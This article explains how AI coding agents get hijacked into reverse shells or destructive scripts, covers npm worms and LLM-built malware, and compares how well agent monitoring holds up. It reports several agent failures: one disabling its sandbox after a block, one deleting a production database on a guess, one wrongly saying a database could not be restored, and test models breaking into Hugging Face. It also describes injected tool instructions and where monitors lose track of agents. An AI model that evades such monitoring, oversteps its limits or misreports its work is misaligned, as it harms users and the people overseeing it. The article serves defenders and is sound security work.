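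| Repository history and GitHub's logs | Which account added a hostile script or rule file | The attacker used a stolen token, or somebody deleted the entries |
| The cloud provider's audit log | Which credential made the call, and from where | The call came from the user's own machine, as it would in an accident |

The session log is usually the best place to start looking for traces. PromptRiskDB, a website that reproduces entries from MITRE's ATLAS catalogue, lists the Amazon Q case under data destruction through an agent's tools. The entry recommends logging an agent's tool calls. Organisations should store the log on another machine, because a destructive script could delete a local copy.

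A session log does not always show what caused a deletion. Another person in the Codex thread reports that everything in a friend's Documents folder on a Mac disappeared on 22 September 2026, the day they first installed and used the Codex app. The person cites the session log as evidence that Codex did not have full access to the machine. That evidence concerns the agent's permissions, but only a matching tool call or process record would show that Codex deleted the files.

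An agent's own explanation is much weaker evidence than its log, because the model writes it afterwards from the text available to it and can be mistaken. Replit's agent, for example, told Lemkin that he could not restore his database, but he then restored it. When the PocketOS team questioned their agent, it wrote that it had guessed instead of checking, and that nobody had asked it to delete anything. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) quotes this answer but also reports that the agent had misinterpreted a command to clean up unused resources. The original request would show which account is right.

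In the Amazon Q case, records outside the victims' machines showed that there was an attacker. Zenity Labs found some of the evidence in GH Archive, an independent copy of public GitHub activity, after the original entries disappeared from GitHub. AWS recommends that other CodeBuild customers search their repository logs for unusual activity by the credentials they gave the service. Zenity co-founder Michael Bargury told The Stack that the pull requests used to steal Amazon's token were still missing from the public evidence. Without them, outsiders can't tell when the attacker first obtained the token or what else the attacker did with it.

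## How do the two patterns differ, and when do they occur together?

A reverse shell gives an attacker access that can last for days, while a destructive script does its damage and ends. They call for different precautions and first responses. They can also occur together. An attacker with a shell can delete files at any time, and at least one recent worm contained both a remote-control channel and a deletion routine.

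| | Reverse shell | Destructive script |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's aim | Control of the machine, with the next step still open | Damage that the author chose in advance |
| Network connection | Essential for as long as the shell is in use | Unnecessary for local files, essential for cloud resources |
| Duration | Minutes to days | Often seconds or minutes |
| Person at the other end | Usually, though a program can send the commands | Nobody |
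| Reversibility | The defender can end the access but can't undo the theft of data | Depends on backups and on how the script did the damage |
| Earliest reliable trace | A shell starts with its input and output on a remote connection | Backups, or many files outside the project, start to disappear |
| Cost of a late alarm | Grows with what the attacker finds and copies | Grows very quickly until nothing is left to lose |

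The attacker's aim explains most of the other rows. A reverse shell needs a lasting connection and a person or program to send commands, because the attacker hasn't yet decided what to take or change. A destructive script can finish on a disconnected laptop if the files are stored there. To delete cloud resources, it needs a connection to the provider, but only for as long as the requests take.

The two patterns also differ in how much a defender can repair afterwards. A defender can close a reverse shell and rebuild the machine, but the attacker will still have any customer list or source code already copied. A good backup can completely undo a deletion, though without one the loss may be permanent. A simple reverse shell normally leaves a reliable trace before the attacker has typed anything, while the first reliable trace of a deletion is usually part of the damage.

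An incident at the software company Trigger.dev shows how much damage a late alarm can allow. On 24 November 2025, an engineer there installed an npm package infected with the worm Shai-Hulud 2.0, which stole credentials from the engineer's laptop. According to Trigger.dev, the attacker first used the engineer's GitHub account at 22:36 UTC. The attacker copied repositories 669 times, more than half of them within about an hour, so even a fairly quick alarm would have come too late to stop many of the copies. But the attacker didn't start overwriting branches (separate lines of work in a repository) and closing pull requests until 15:27 the next day. An alarm during those 17 hours could have prevented the destruction, which took ten minutes.

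That attacker used stolen credentials rather than a reverse shell, but a shell can also sit idle for hours before somebody uses it to destroy data. Dark Reading reports that, after the Sony breach, the US National Security Agency said an attacker with privileged control of a network can steal or destroy everything on it.

### What limits each pattern

Restricting outgoing connections to approved destinations blocks a reverse shell to an unknown server, but it does not stop a script already on the machine from deleting local files. It may keep the script from reaching the machine, unless the payload comes by a permitted route, such as DNS in the 0DIN demonstration. The approved list also has to include the services that developers need, and attackers can use those too, as when Shai-Hulud 2.0 set up its remote control through GitHub.

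A defender can limit deletion by restricting what the agent can change. If the agent can read a folder but not write to it, a script running with the agent's permissions cannot empty that folder. Snapshots preserve the state of a disk or database at one moment, and the victim can restore that state if the agent's credentials can't delete the snapshots too. Narrow cloud permissions also help, since a token limited to the test environment could not have deleted PocketOS's production database or the backups stored with it.

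These measures don't close a reverse shell. The attacker can still copy everything in a read-only folder and use the machine to reach other machines. Restoring a snapshot taken after the break-in may bring back the attacker's login key or scheduled job.

Limits on deletion protect against mistakes as well as attacks. A guide from NIST, the American standards agency, lists honest mistakes alongside destructive malware and malicious insiders as reasons to protect data. Limits enforced by another company's servers can also keep working after an attacker compromises a developer's laptop. In the Trigger.dev attack, GitHub refused four attempted overwrites because Trigger.dev had protected the branches involved, but the attacker overwrote 199 unprotected branches in 16 repositories.

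A sandbox's file and network limits determine which of the two attacks it prevents. An agent confined to a project folder with no network access can't open a reverse shell to the internet, but it can delete the project. If the project is read-only but the network is open, the agent can still give an attacker a shell. If the sandbox contains a powerful cloud token and allows connections to the provider, a script inside it can delete a production database.

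Some precautions work before either kind of payload runs. After its incident, Trigger.dev turned off the scripts that npm packages run during installation and began refusing packages less than three days old. Infinum's *When Revoking a Token Wipes a Machine*, a software company's account of a similar campaign in May 2026, reports that the community usually caught the infected versions within 12 to 36 hours. A waiting period would therefore have kept most of them out, but it relies on someone else examining or installing the package first.

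### The first response and the cost of a wrong guess

After a reverse shell, defenders usually start by disconnecting the machine from the network but leave it switched on, because its memory may contain evidence. They then revoke every credential the shell could have read, look for other ways back in and rebuild the machine. Disconnecting the machine ends the session, but the attacker can still use copied credentials elsewhere. Revocation may also be incomplete. Trigger.dev could not revoke its engineer's existing AWS sessions, so about an hour after cutting off the GitHub account, it added a policy that denied those sessions access.

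After a deletion, the defender should first stop the process and anything it started, then prevent further writes to the disk, which could overwrite deleted files that may still be recoverable. The defender should restore files only after removing the cause. If the deletion is happening in the cloud, there may be no local process worth stopping, and the defender has to disable the credential instead.

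A defender who mistakes a local deletion for a reverse shell may disconnect the machine and start changing passwords while the script keeps deleting files. If they instead mistake a reverse shell for a local deletion, they may stop the visible process, restore the files and close the incident while the attacker still has the access keys. Connecting a backup drive to that machine could also expose the backups to the attacker, and the restored files may overwrite evidence.

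If nobody can find the process that is deleting files, switching the machine off saves the remaining ones, but it also erases the memory, which may hold the only copy of a reverse shell's payload. If the agent runs in a virtual machine, the defender can pause the virtual machine and save its memory. Pausing it interrupts both a local deletion and a remote session.

The attacker was overwriting Trigger.dev's branches from other machines, so pausing or disconnecting the laptop would not have stopped it. The overwriting stopped when the company removed the engineer's account from its GitHub organisation, about four minutes after staff noticed a flood of notifications. Staff then restored all 199 branches within seven hours, using GitHub's record of recent changes and copies held elsewhere.

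### Shai-Hulud 2.0 (November 2025)

Shai-Hulud 2.0 is a worm, a program that spreads itself, rather than an injected agent. It runs when a person, a build server or an agent installs an infected npm package. It is relevant here because it contains both remote control and deletion.

Datadog Security Labs' *The Shai-Hulud 2.0 npm worm* (2025) reports 796 infected packages with more than 20 million combined weekly downloads. The worm collects credentials for GitHub, npm and cloud services and publishes them in public GitHub repositories. If it finds an npm token, it adds itself to up to 100 of the victim's packages.

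For remote control, the worm installs a self-hosted runner, GitHub's program for running a project's automated jobs on the owner's machine. The runner connects out to GitHub and waits for jobs, so the attacker can send it commands by posting on GitHub. This serves much the same purpose as a reverse shell, but the machine connects to a familiar company, and no shell needs its input and output attached to that connection. When Datadog Security Labs published its analysis, it believed the attacker had not yet used this channel.

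The worm deletes files only if it can neither steal nor spread. Koi's analysis, as reported by The Hacker News (2025), lists four conditions that must all hold: the worm cannot log in to GitHub, cannot create a GitHub repository, cannot obtain a GitHub token from anywhere, and cannot find an npm token.

The worm also searches for GitHub tokens stolen from other victims, so a machine with no credentials of its own may escape deletion while those victims' repositories remain online.

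Unit 42 calls the deletion "punitive sabotage", while GitLab (2025) considers it a defence against attempts to shut the worm down. GitLab writes that the worm continuously monitors its access, and warns that it could destroy users' data on thousands of machines at once if GitHub deleted the worm's repositories or npm revoked stolen tokens in bulk.

Datadog Security Labs describes only a check during the worm's run, and the code in both reports shows a single check. If that is the only check, a mass clean-up would not affect machines where the worm had already finished. It could still endanger newly infected machines, because the worm would have no other victim's GitHub token to use.

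Disconnecting a machine from the network, the usual response to a reverse shell, might also trigger the deletion. A machine that loses its connection before the check cannot log in to GitHub or fetch a token, so if it also has no npm token, all four conditions hold. Neither GitLab nor Datadog Security Labs reports testing this. But a complete network block might prevent the worm from downloading Bun, the legitimate software it needs to run.

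Interrupting the worm could save more files on Windows than on Linux or macOS. On Windows, it deletes the files first and then overwrites the freed space, so some may be recoverable if somebody stops it between the two steps. On Linux and macOS, it overwrites each file before deleting it, which GitLab says makes recovery nearly impossible. Neither report describes a victim whose files the worm deleted.

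### Later worms that react when a token stops working

According to Infinum, the malware in the May 2026 campaign known as Mini Shai-Hulud checked every 60 seconds for 24 hours whether a stolen GitHub token still worked. If somebody revoked the token, which is a normal emergency response, the malware wiped the user's home folder. In some cases it published a warning that revoking the token would trigger the wipe, alongside the stolen data. The security company Akamai sees the campaign as the first concrete sign that TeamPCP, the group responsible, may be moving from stealing credentials towards extortion.

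Infinum told all its engineers not to revoke tokens or stop processes on their own machines. It then scanned every company device centrally and found no infections. If it had found an infected machine, it would have disconnected it and copied its disk and memory for investigators before replacing any credentials.

In August 2026, another worm with a similar monitor spread through keyv and related npm packages. *Don't Revoke That Token Yet* (Marinho, 2026) explains that when GitHub rejected the stolen token, the monitor ran a command supplied by the attacker. The attacker could change that command remotely, so defenders could not tell in advance whether it would delete files, reinstall the malware or do nothing. Disconnecting the machine was safe because the monitor reacted to a rejection from GitHub, which a disconnected machine could not receive.

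Marinho recommends disconnecting the machine, preserving the evidence, removing the monitor and only then revoking the credentials, starting with the npm token to stop the worm from spreading. Until then, the attacker can still use any credentials already copied. Removing an account from an organisation, as Trigger.dev did, might protect the organisation's repositories without invalidating the token, but a monitor triggered by any refused request could still react.

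Two of these worms also involve AI agents directly. The keyv worm's source repository contained a Claude Code setting that started the malware when a session began in the folder. The agent's software ran the command, so the model could not refuse it. The other worm, SANDWORM_MODE, used prompt injection. The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Packages Harvest Crypto Keys, CI Secrets, and API Tokens* (2026) reports that the worm added a fake tool server to Claude Code, Cursor and other assistants. The server's tools contained instructions to collect login keys and cloud credentials for later theft. The worm also had a routine for wiping the home folder, switched off by default. This routine was ordinary code that did not rely on the injected agent.

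| Malware | What triggers the destructive routine | If the defender revokes tokens first | If the defender disconnects the machine first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shai-Hulud 2.0 | No GitHub access and no npm token | May cause deletion | May cause deletion, but untested |
| SANDWORM_MODE | Loss of access to GitHub and npm, if the routine is on | May cause deletion | May cause deletion, but untested |
| Mini Shai-Hulud | Revocation of the stolen token | Wipes the home folder | Infinum's planned first step |
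| keyv worm | GitHub's rejection of the stolen token | Runs an unknown command | Safe, according to Marinho |

The technique was still in use in October 2026. Antipov (2026) reports in *Shai-Hulud прошёл через парадный вход. Официальный Tensorlake стал червём* that after an attack on the official Tensorlake package, revoking a stolen key could trigger file destruction.

### MalTerminal

MalTerminal is an attacker's own program that uses a language model as a component. It is not an injected agent either, since it works without hijacking the victim's assistant. SentinelLABS, the research group of the security company SentinelOne, presented it in September 2025. Security Affairs' *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer* describes a Windows program that uses OpenAI's GPT-4 to write either ransomware or a reverse shell on demand. It relies on an outdated version of OpenAI's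 interface, which suggests that it is an early example of such tools. There is no evidence that anyone used it in an attack, according to The Hacker News (2025), and it may have been a proof of concept or a tool for security testers.

MalTerminal's ransomware or reverse shell does not exist until GPT-4 writes it, so a scanner cannot find it in the original file. But the program has to contain a prompt and the API key that gives it access to the model. In *LABScon25 Replay*, Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro describe searching a year of files on VirusTotal, a public malware-scanning service, and finding more than 7,000 samples that contained over 6,000 different API keys. A key does not prove that a program is malicious, so the researchers also searched for prompts and used language models to judge their intent, which led them to MalTerminal.

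An analyst who finds the program can't tell from the file alone whether to respond to a reverse shell or to encryption. The right response depends on what the operator requested and what the generated code did. A firewall that blocked OpenAI's servers would prevent both outcomes, since the program needs GPT-4 to write its payload, but on a machine whose coding agent uses an OpenAI model, the firewall has to allow those connections.

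## How can a monitor notice unusual commands from an agent?

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to correct the spelling in a project's manual, and planted text leads the agent to run the project's setup script. The script reads the user's cloud key, deletes a folder outside the project and uses the key to delete a storage bucket. A defender can look for evidence of this in five places, and the command leaves a different record in each.

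| Place | What it records | What it misses | Can it block? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool call | A request to run a script | Everything the script does | Yes, before the script starts |
| Process ancestry | The agent started a shell, which started the script and a cloud command-line program | The user's request, and anything a program does without starting another | Usually alerts only, though some security software can end a process |
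| System calls | The opening of the key file, each deletion and each connection | The user's request, and the contents of encrypted connections | Falco only reports |
| Network traffic | A connection to the cloud provider | The local deletions, and the request inside the encrypted connection | A firewall can refuse the connection |
| Cloud audit log | The deletion of the bucket, with the credential and address behind it | Everything on the user's machine | No, it records requests after the provider receives them |

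No row contains both the request for spelling corrections and the deletions, so a defender has to combine records from several places to notice that they don't match.

### Checking the tool call before it runs

Many coding agents provide hooks, points in the agent's loop where its software runs an outside program. Cursor, for example, can run a program before a shell command and wait for it to allow the command, deny it or have the user decide.

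Prempti, an experimental project that the Falco team introduced on 12 May 2026, uses a hook to apply Falco rules to an agent's tool calls. According to CNCF, the foundation that hosts Falco, the hook sends each tool call to Falco's rule engine, which compares details such as the command text, file path and working folder with the rules. The call then goes ahead, waits for the user's approval, or fails with an explanation to the agent. At its introduction, Prempti supported only Claude Code, with Codex support planned.

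Prempti's default rules deny access to the folders that hold login keys and cloud credentials, and prompt the user about files outside the project. Other rules check for destructive commands, reverse shells, encoded payloads and changes that would outlast the session. *Introducing Prempti* (Rosland, 2026) gives the example of an agent that tries to save a file in the folder for SSH keys and has the write blocked by Prempti.

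Prempti enforces its verdicts by default, but it also has a monitor mode that only records them. CNCF recommends starting in monitor mode to see what the agent normally accesses.

The rules apply to what the agent declares it will do. CNCF explains that if an agent compiles a program and runs it, Prempti receives those two commands but not the program's system calls. Prempti would therefore have had a hostile command to examine in the case of NVIDIA's planted issue, as it would when an agent writes such a command itself. In the 0DIN demonstration, it would have received only a routine initialisation command. Neither CNCF nor Rosland reports how many attacks the rules stop or how often they interrupt normal work.

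A denial also leaves the agent running. Its explanation helps an uncompromised agent find a permitted way to do its task, but a compromised one may look for another way to obey the attacker. In Forever Security's test of Cursor's browser, the agent switched off the sandbox after a block and tried again. Prempti has rules for attempts to disable a sandbox, but it is still worth having a person review several denials in one session.

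### Hooks that only record

Elastic's *13 million tool calls* describes a script of about 280 lines that monitors employees' agents. Cursor's hooks run the script on each machine, where it approves every action and logs the user, tool, command and file path. In the two months after its rollout in May 2026, it recorded more than 13 million events from over 1,100 machines.

The hook fires only for the agent, so this log can show whether the agent or the developer chose a command, which the operating system's records often can't show.

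Defenders can also use the log as a baseline. Agents read files about four times as often as they ran shell commands. They frequently opened settings files that contain passwords, because those files also hold connection details the agents needed. Elastic suggests looking for departures from what is normal on each machine. If agents on a machine normally read four such files a day, twenty reads in an hour of files outside the project would be worth investigating.

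An agent may have been active even if the log is empty. Elastic's script never ran when the path to it contained a space, and Cursor gave no error. Cursor also reads its hook settings only at start-up, so the company's deployment tools reported success while no events arrived. A developer with administrator rights can also remove the hooks. Elastic therefore recommends comparing the log with a separate inventory of machines that have the agent installed, and treating it as a warning if an active machine suddenly stops sending events.

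By default, Cursor lets an action proceed if the hook program crashes. That suits a hook that only keeps records, since a crash leaves a gap in the log but doesn't interrupt anyone's work. A company that uses hooks to stop attacks should switch Cursor to the setting that blocks the action when the hook fails.

To protect privacy, Elastic leaves prompts, file contents and the model's replies out of its log. The log could show that an agent ran the setup script, but not that the user had asked for spelling corrections.

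### What three agents look like in system calls

In *AI coding agents are running on your machines*, Hernández and Lo Prete (2026) recorded the system calls of Claude Code, Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI for the security company Sysdig. All three agents use the same loop of tool calls and start a new, short-lived shell for each command.

One recorded session went through this loop five times in ten seconds. The developer saw a single reply, but the kernel (the core of the operating system) recorded several encrypted connections and 64 program starts, about 13 per pass. A rule that treated many program starts as an attack would fire constantly during normal work.

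The agents were also hard to identify. Codex CLI is a separate program with its own path, and Claude Code is built on the JavaScript runtime Bun. Gemini CLI, however, runs inside Node.js, which the computer may also use for many unrelated programs. A monitor needs the installation path and process ancestry to work out which Node.js process is the agent.

Sysdig wrote four kinds of rule for these agents:

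- **Installation.** This rule tells a company that an agent is present.
- **Access to the agent's settings.** It fires when a program that isn't part of the agent opens the folder where the agent keeps its login tokens and settings.
- **Sensitive file reads.** It fires when the agent opens files such as stored credentials.
- **Disabled safety controls.** It fires when somebody starts the agent with an option that turns off approval or the sandbox.

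None of the four deals with deletion. Hernández and Lo Prete say that existing rules for reverse shells work on anything an agent starts, so an organisation that monitors its Linux servers may have useful coverage before it adds any rules for agents. Sysdig offers the new rules to paying customers. It says it tuned them on production systems but gives no detection or false positive rates.

Hernández and Lo Prete prefer kernel monitoring because an agent's own permission prompts and sandbox run with the same privileges as the agent. An attacker who controls the agent may be able to make it disable these protections, but the kernel still records what the agent does. The same objection partly applies to Prempti, which runs under the user's account. CNCF accepts that Prempti is not a sandbox and recommends Falco's kernel monitoring for activity that tool calls don't reveal. On Linux, a defender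 can use both tools. Prempti could refuse an openly destructive command, and Falco's redirection rule could report a reverse shell that a harmless-looking script opened in a container.

### Network traffic and cloud audit logs

When traffic is encrypted, network rules have to rely mainly on addresses, as Elastic's rule for new domains does. Elastic also has a rule for connections to common model providers, which it recommends for learning what is normal rather than for detecting attacks. Neither rule would help much with the setup script in the example, because many developers' machines contact a cloud provider all day.

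Cloud logs are more useful when an attacker takes a credential and uses it elsewhere. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on a server that processed datasets, collected credentials there and used them to enter several of the company's internal server clusters. The models were the attackers, not a victim's compromised agents, but they used the stolen credentials in an ordinary way.

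In its analysis of the Hugging Face breach, Elastic recommends combining records from the first server with audit logs from the clusters and cloud provider. Software on the server could have recorded the attacker collecting credentials, and the audit logs would show how the attacker then used them. Warning signs include a long-lived key used from a new address, one access token used from several addresses, and a sudden series of requests to list resources or read secrets. Elastic matched its detection rules to public descriptions of the attack and replayed the intrusion with mock data, so its article doesn't measure how the rules would have performed at Hugging Face.

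These signs are weaker when a compromised agent deletes cloud resources from its user's own machine, because the request comes from the usual address with the usual key. In the setup script example, the log would still record the bucket's deletion, but the deletion might be the only thing that looks unusual.

### Starting an agent with approval turned off

Some agents have a start-up option that turns off requests for approval. Elastic's *GenAI CLI Started with Unsafe Permission Bypass* looks for these options when the command-line versions of Claude Code, Codex, Gemini, GitHub Copilot or OpenCode start. It matches the program's name or path together with its start-up arguments.

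The signal indicates increased risk rather than an attack, and Elastic gives it medium severity. Developers in a hurry use these options, and so do companies that run automated systems with nobody present to approve actions. Every start produces a new alert, so Elastic suggests exceptions for approved machines and users.

Hernández and Lo Prete consider this the most immediately useful of Sysdig's four rules because the alert comes before the agent has done anything. Elastic's version searches stored events every five minutes, so a script that deletes everything in the first minute would often finish before the alert arrived. The alert may therefore be more useful for correcting a risky habit than for interrupting an attack.

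The rule covers only the start-up command. Cursor's auto-run is a setting in the editor, so a company has to check it separately. The tampered Amazon Q release was supposed to start an agent with its approval prompts off, which is the behaviour the rule is meant to detect, but Amazon Q isn't one of the five agents on Elastic's list. Companies need to add any other agents their staff use.

### Rare child processes and sudden increases

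If an agent starts a program that it rarely uses, the program may be part of an attack. Elastic's *GenAI Process Compiling or Generating Executables* applies this idea to compilers and packaging tools, which turn source code into programs. Elastic considers it unusual for an agent to compile code on its own.

Whether a command is unusual depends heavily on the project. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a paper on monitoring agents, lists compilation as a normal step when an agent fixes a bug. An agent that works on a C program may need to compile it after every change, while one that edits a website may never compile anything. A monitor would therefore identify unusual commands more reliably with a baseline for each team or project than with one rule for everyone.

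Elastic's *Execution via OpenClaw Agent* is a broader rule that fires when OpenClaw, running in Node.js, directly starts one of about fifteen kinds of program, including shells, Python and download tools. OpenClaw also uses shells for ordinary tasks, so the rule would produce many alerts wherever employees are allowed to use OpenClaw. Its alerts are more informative on machines where nobody should be running OpenClaw.

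Elastic also has a rule that detects spikes in the number of processes that an agent or its tool servers start. A simpler rule records individual processes, including routine ones such as checking a code repository's status. As in the July 2026 tunnel case, Elastic treats these spikes as background until a more serious event appears, such as access to secrets or a new tunnel.

A spike in the number of programs an agent starts is a poor test for a reverse shell or a destructive script. A deletion program can do all its damage without starting another process, and an attacker who types commands into a reverse shell may start fewer programs than the agent did during normal work. The test works better for automated attacks that try many commands quickly. Elastic's analysis of the Hugging Face breach suggests other signs of an automated attacker, such as repeating an action that has already succeeded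 or following a skilful step with a malformed command.

### Tracing a process back to the agent

The program that triggers an alert is often several steps below the agent, so a rule has to look beyond the program's immediate parent.

Elastic (2026) does this with a rule that connects alerts from its security software to coding agents. The software stores the identifiers of a process's ancestors with each event. Every five minutes, the rule examines the previous nine minutes of events in four steps:

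1. It looks for processes whose parent has the name of a known agent, such as Claude, Cursor or Codex. For OpenClaw, it checks the command line of Node.js instead. It collects the identifiers of these agent processes.
2. It compares these identifiers with the list of ancestors in each security alert. A match means the alert came from a descendant of an agent, however many processes lie between them.
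3. It discards nine kinds of alert, including one for persistence through an AI tool.
4. It groups the remaining alerts by machine and agent process, and fires if a group contains at least two different detections.

Requiring two rules to fire reduces noise, since an installation script might set off one by accident but is less likely to set off two. However, a single accurate alert won't trigger the combined alert. Elastic rates the combined alert critical, its highest severity, although it notes that builds and package installations can cause false alarms. The individual alerts still exist if the combined one doesn't fire, so an analyst shouldn't rely on the combined rule alone.

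Rules that match only the agent's own process can miss what its child processes do. Elastic's *GenAI Process Accessing Sensitive Files* (2025) fires when the agent itself opens certain credential files, but not when a shell started by the agent opens them. On Linux, the January 2026 version also received only records of file creation, so it couldn't detect an agent reading an existing key. Sysdig's rule for sensitive file reads works from system calls, so it can detect some of the reads that Elastic's rule misses.

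### Where ancestry is lost

The link between an agent and a process can break for several reasons:

- **Another program starts the process.** If an agent creates a scheduled job or a start-up item, the operating system later starts the program itself. This happened in Elastic's tunnel case. Containers cause a similar problem, because the container software usually starts the programs inside them.
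- **The process runs on another machine.** When an agent logs in to a server, the server records its commands as children of the remote-login service. Someone has to match the connection records of the two machines to find the agent.
- **The monitor doesn't recognise the agent.** Elastic's ancestry rule looks for a program called "gemini-cli", but Hernández and Lo Prete found that Gemini CLI appears as Node.js. The rule may therefore miss that agent, and organisations that use it should test this.
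- **Too much time has passed.** An attacker may leave a reverse shell idle and return after the agent has finished. The later alerts still contain the shell's ancestry, but the rule may not find the agent's identifier in the last nine minutes of events. An analyst can recover the link by searching a longer period.

A monitor that relies on process ancestry can also mistake a developer's command for the agent's. When a developer types a command into Cursor's built-in terminal, the new process appears below Cursor in the process tree, just as it does when Cursor's agent runs a command. The hook log would show whether the agent made a matching tool call.

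A missing or misleading link doesn't change what the process did, so an alert about stolen credentials or persistence still deserves attention.

### Comparing a command with the user's request

A command unrelated to the user's task is the signal most specific to a compromised agent, but it is also the hardest to detect automatically. Detection requires a record of what the user asked for and what the machine did, and a judgment about whether the two match. Elastic's hook log does not include the request, and Sysdig's rules do not interpret it.

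Zheng and colleagues' AgentSight collects both. It uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, verified programs inside the kernel. One program reads the agent's messages to and from the model inside the encryption library, before encryption or after decryption. Another records program starts, opened files and network connections, but only for the agent and its descendant processes. This reduces the user's privacy, because AgentSight captures the prompts and replies that Elastic chose to leave out.

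AgentSight then uses three clues to connect the model's replies with events on the machine:

- **Process ancestry.** The event came from the agent or a program below it.
- **Timing.** The event occurred within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after a reply.
- **Matching text.** A command, file name or web address in the reply also appears in a system call.

Each clue can fail separately. In the 0DIN demonstration, matching text would have connected the model's reply only to the initialisation command. AgentSight would have needed process ancestry to connect the reply to the reverse shell.

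Finally, AgentSight gives the combined record to a second language model and instructs it to act as a security analyst. The model returns an explanation and a confidence score. The analysis runs separately from the agent's work, so the system records and explains an attack rather than blocking it.

The researchers tested this on one prompt injection. They asked an agent to download and build a C project whose notes directed it to a web page, where hidden instructions presented a hostile command as part of the build. The agent followed the command, read the machine's list of user accounts and sent it to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and the second model gave the session a high attack score because the agent's actions did not fit its stated goal.

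That demonstration is useful, but it doesn't measure accuracy. Zheng and colleagues staged the attack themselves, report no detection or false positive rate, and don't say how the second model scored harmless sessions. The mismatch was also fairly clear, since building a program doesn't require sending away a list of accounts. The AI Now Institute's geopy test would be harder, because its hostile script seemed to fit the user's request. The second model could also be vulnerable to prompt injection, because it has to read text that the attacker may have written.

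The researchers ran three tasks with Claude Code, three times each with and without AgentSight. With AgentSight, compiling a project took 0.4% longer, exploring its code took 3.4% longer and writing new code took 4.9% longer. The paper's claim of a slowdown of less than 3% refers to the average, which was 2.9%.

Zheng and colleagues argue that system calls mean little without the instructions behind them, because a compromised agent and an honest one can make the same calls. Hernández and Lo Prete prefer to detect the behaviour itself, since different attacks often end in the same action. Their approach works better for reverse shells, because a shell that takes its input from an unknown server is suspicious whatever the user requested, and a rule about system calls can detect it directly. Zheng and colleagues' argument applies better to destructive scripts, since whether deleting a folder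 is an attack, a mistake or what the user wanted often depends on the request.

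## How often do the detectors raise false alarms or miss attacks?

A detector's false positive rate is the share of harmless events that it wrongly flags, and its miss rate is the share of hostile events that it lets through. Lowering one usually raises the other. Hostile commands are so rare that even a false positive rate of 0.1% can produce a hundred false alarms for every correct one.

### A week of alerts from ordinary coding agents

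In July 2026, the security company Sophos reported in *When AI agents look like attackers* that its rules for catching intruders were firing on its customers' coding agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. The report covers seven days of Windows records from June 2026.

Some of Sophos's rules block an action, while others silently record it. Credential access accounted for 56.2% of the blocking rules' hits, followed by execution with 28.8%. Among the silent rules, evasion (38.5%) and command and control (34.0%) were the largest categories. Sophos counted machines rather than alerts, so these figures show how widespread each kind of alert was, not how often it occurred.

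The credential rule triggered most often detects programs that decrypt passwords and other data saved by a browser. Sophos traced one example to Claude Code using the browser skill from GStack, a popular collection of skills for agents. The skill decrypted the data to control a browser session, which Sophos considers almost certainly harmless. In another example, Claude Code closed the browser, ran a Python script that read the browser's stored credentials, and listed the logins saved in Windows, but Sophos doesn't establish why it did so.

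Codex set off two rules while trying to download Python from its official website. Sophos' software blocked the built-in Windows tool Codex was using. After several more attempts, Codex switched to a second tool, which the software also blocked. Human intruders often change tools like this when something stops them.

Sophos describes changing only one rule, which is more than five years old. The rule looks for a style of text formatting that attackers use to disguise PowerShell commands. Agents now write harmless PowerShell in a similar style, so Sophos adjusted the rule to reduce these false alarms. Sophos argues that many of the other rules should keep firing, because decrypting browser passwords is risky whoever does it.

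Sophos sells the software and presents the alerts as proof that its protections work as designed. Its admission that they block harmless work is more credible, since it gains little from saying so. But it doesn't report how many machines ran agents or how many agent actions triggered nothing, so nobody can calculate a false positive rate from its data. One week of data also can't show the clear trend Sophos claims to see.

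There is still a good argument for keeping the rules strict, because if Sophos ignored everything Claude Code did, it would also ignore a compromised Claude Code. Attackers look for such gaps. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) describes an intruder who used about a dozen AI agents to test malware against Sophos and two competing products.

### Why most alarms can be false

The share of alarms that are real depends on how common attacks are as well as on the detector:

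share of alarms that are real = (h × d) ÷ (h × d + (1 − h) × f)

- **h** is the share of all commands that are hostile.
- **d** is the detection rate, the share of hostile commands that the detector flags.
- **f** is the false positive rate.

Suppose a company's agents run 1,000,000 commands a day and 10 of them are hostile. A detector with a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1% flags 9 of the hostile commands and about 1,000 of the 999,990 harmless ones. Only 9 of its 1,009 alarms, or 0.9%, are real. At ten minutes per alarm, the company would need about 21 analysts working eight-hour days to review them all.

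Better detection would hardly help. A detector that caught all ten attacks would raise the share of real alarms only to 1%. Reducing the false positive rate has a much larger effect:

| False positive rate | False alarms a day | Real alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 9 | 0.09% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 9 | 8% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 9 | 47% |
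| 0.0001% | 1 | 9 | 90% |

The figure of ten hostile commands is an assumption. At most companies the number is probably zero on most days, and every alarm on those days is false.

### What a second signal adds

A company could require two detectors to flag the same command before it raises an alarm. If both have the error rates above and their mistakes are independent, they will both flag one in a million harmless commands (0.1% × 0.1%), or about one false alarm a day. They will both flag 81% of hostile commands (90% × 90%), so about 89% of alarms will be real. But the company will miss almost two of the ten attacks instead of one.

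Two detectors are independent if a false alarm from one doesn't make a false alarm from the other more likely. If the second detector instead flags half of the harmless commands that the first one flags, there would be 500 false alarms a day, and only 1.6% of alarms would be real.

Signals from a single agent are seldom independent, because one task can cause several. Codex's failed Python download triggered two Sophos rules, so a monitor that requires two different detections would still have raised an alarm. In Elastic's tunnel case, several alerts fit the same harmless explanation, so those after the first did little to help an analyst distinguish an ordinary user from an intruder.

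Two signals are more likely to be independent if their false alarms have different causes. This might be true of a rule that flags redirected input and a check that a program is doing what the user asked. A harmless program that takes its input from a network connection can trigger the rule and still pass the check.

### Reverse-shell detection before coding agents

Trizna and colleagues aimed for a false positive rate of 0.001% in their 2024 work on detecting reverse shells built from standard Linux tools. Their harmless commands came from a company network of about 50,000 Linux machines, which recorded around 12 million events a day. Because they had few real attack commands, they generated more by filling in templates of known reverse shells with varied addresses, file names and other details. They reserved 30% of the templates for testing and collected the harmless test commands a month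 after the training data.

At a false positive rate of 0.001%, the best model detected 99.94% of the reverse shells. The same type of model detected 7.12% when trained on a single standard version of each attack. Existing signature rules detected 3.37%, and models that only looked for unusual commands detected none.

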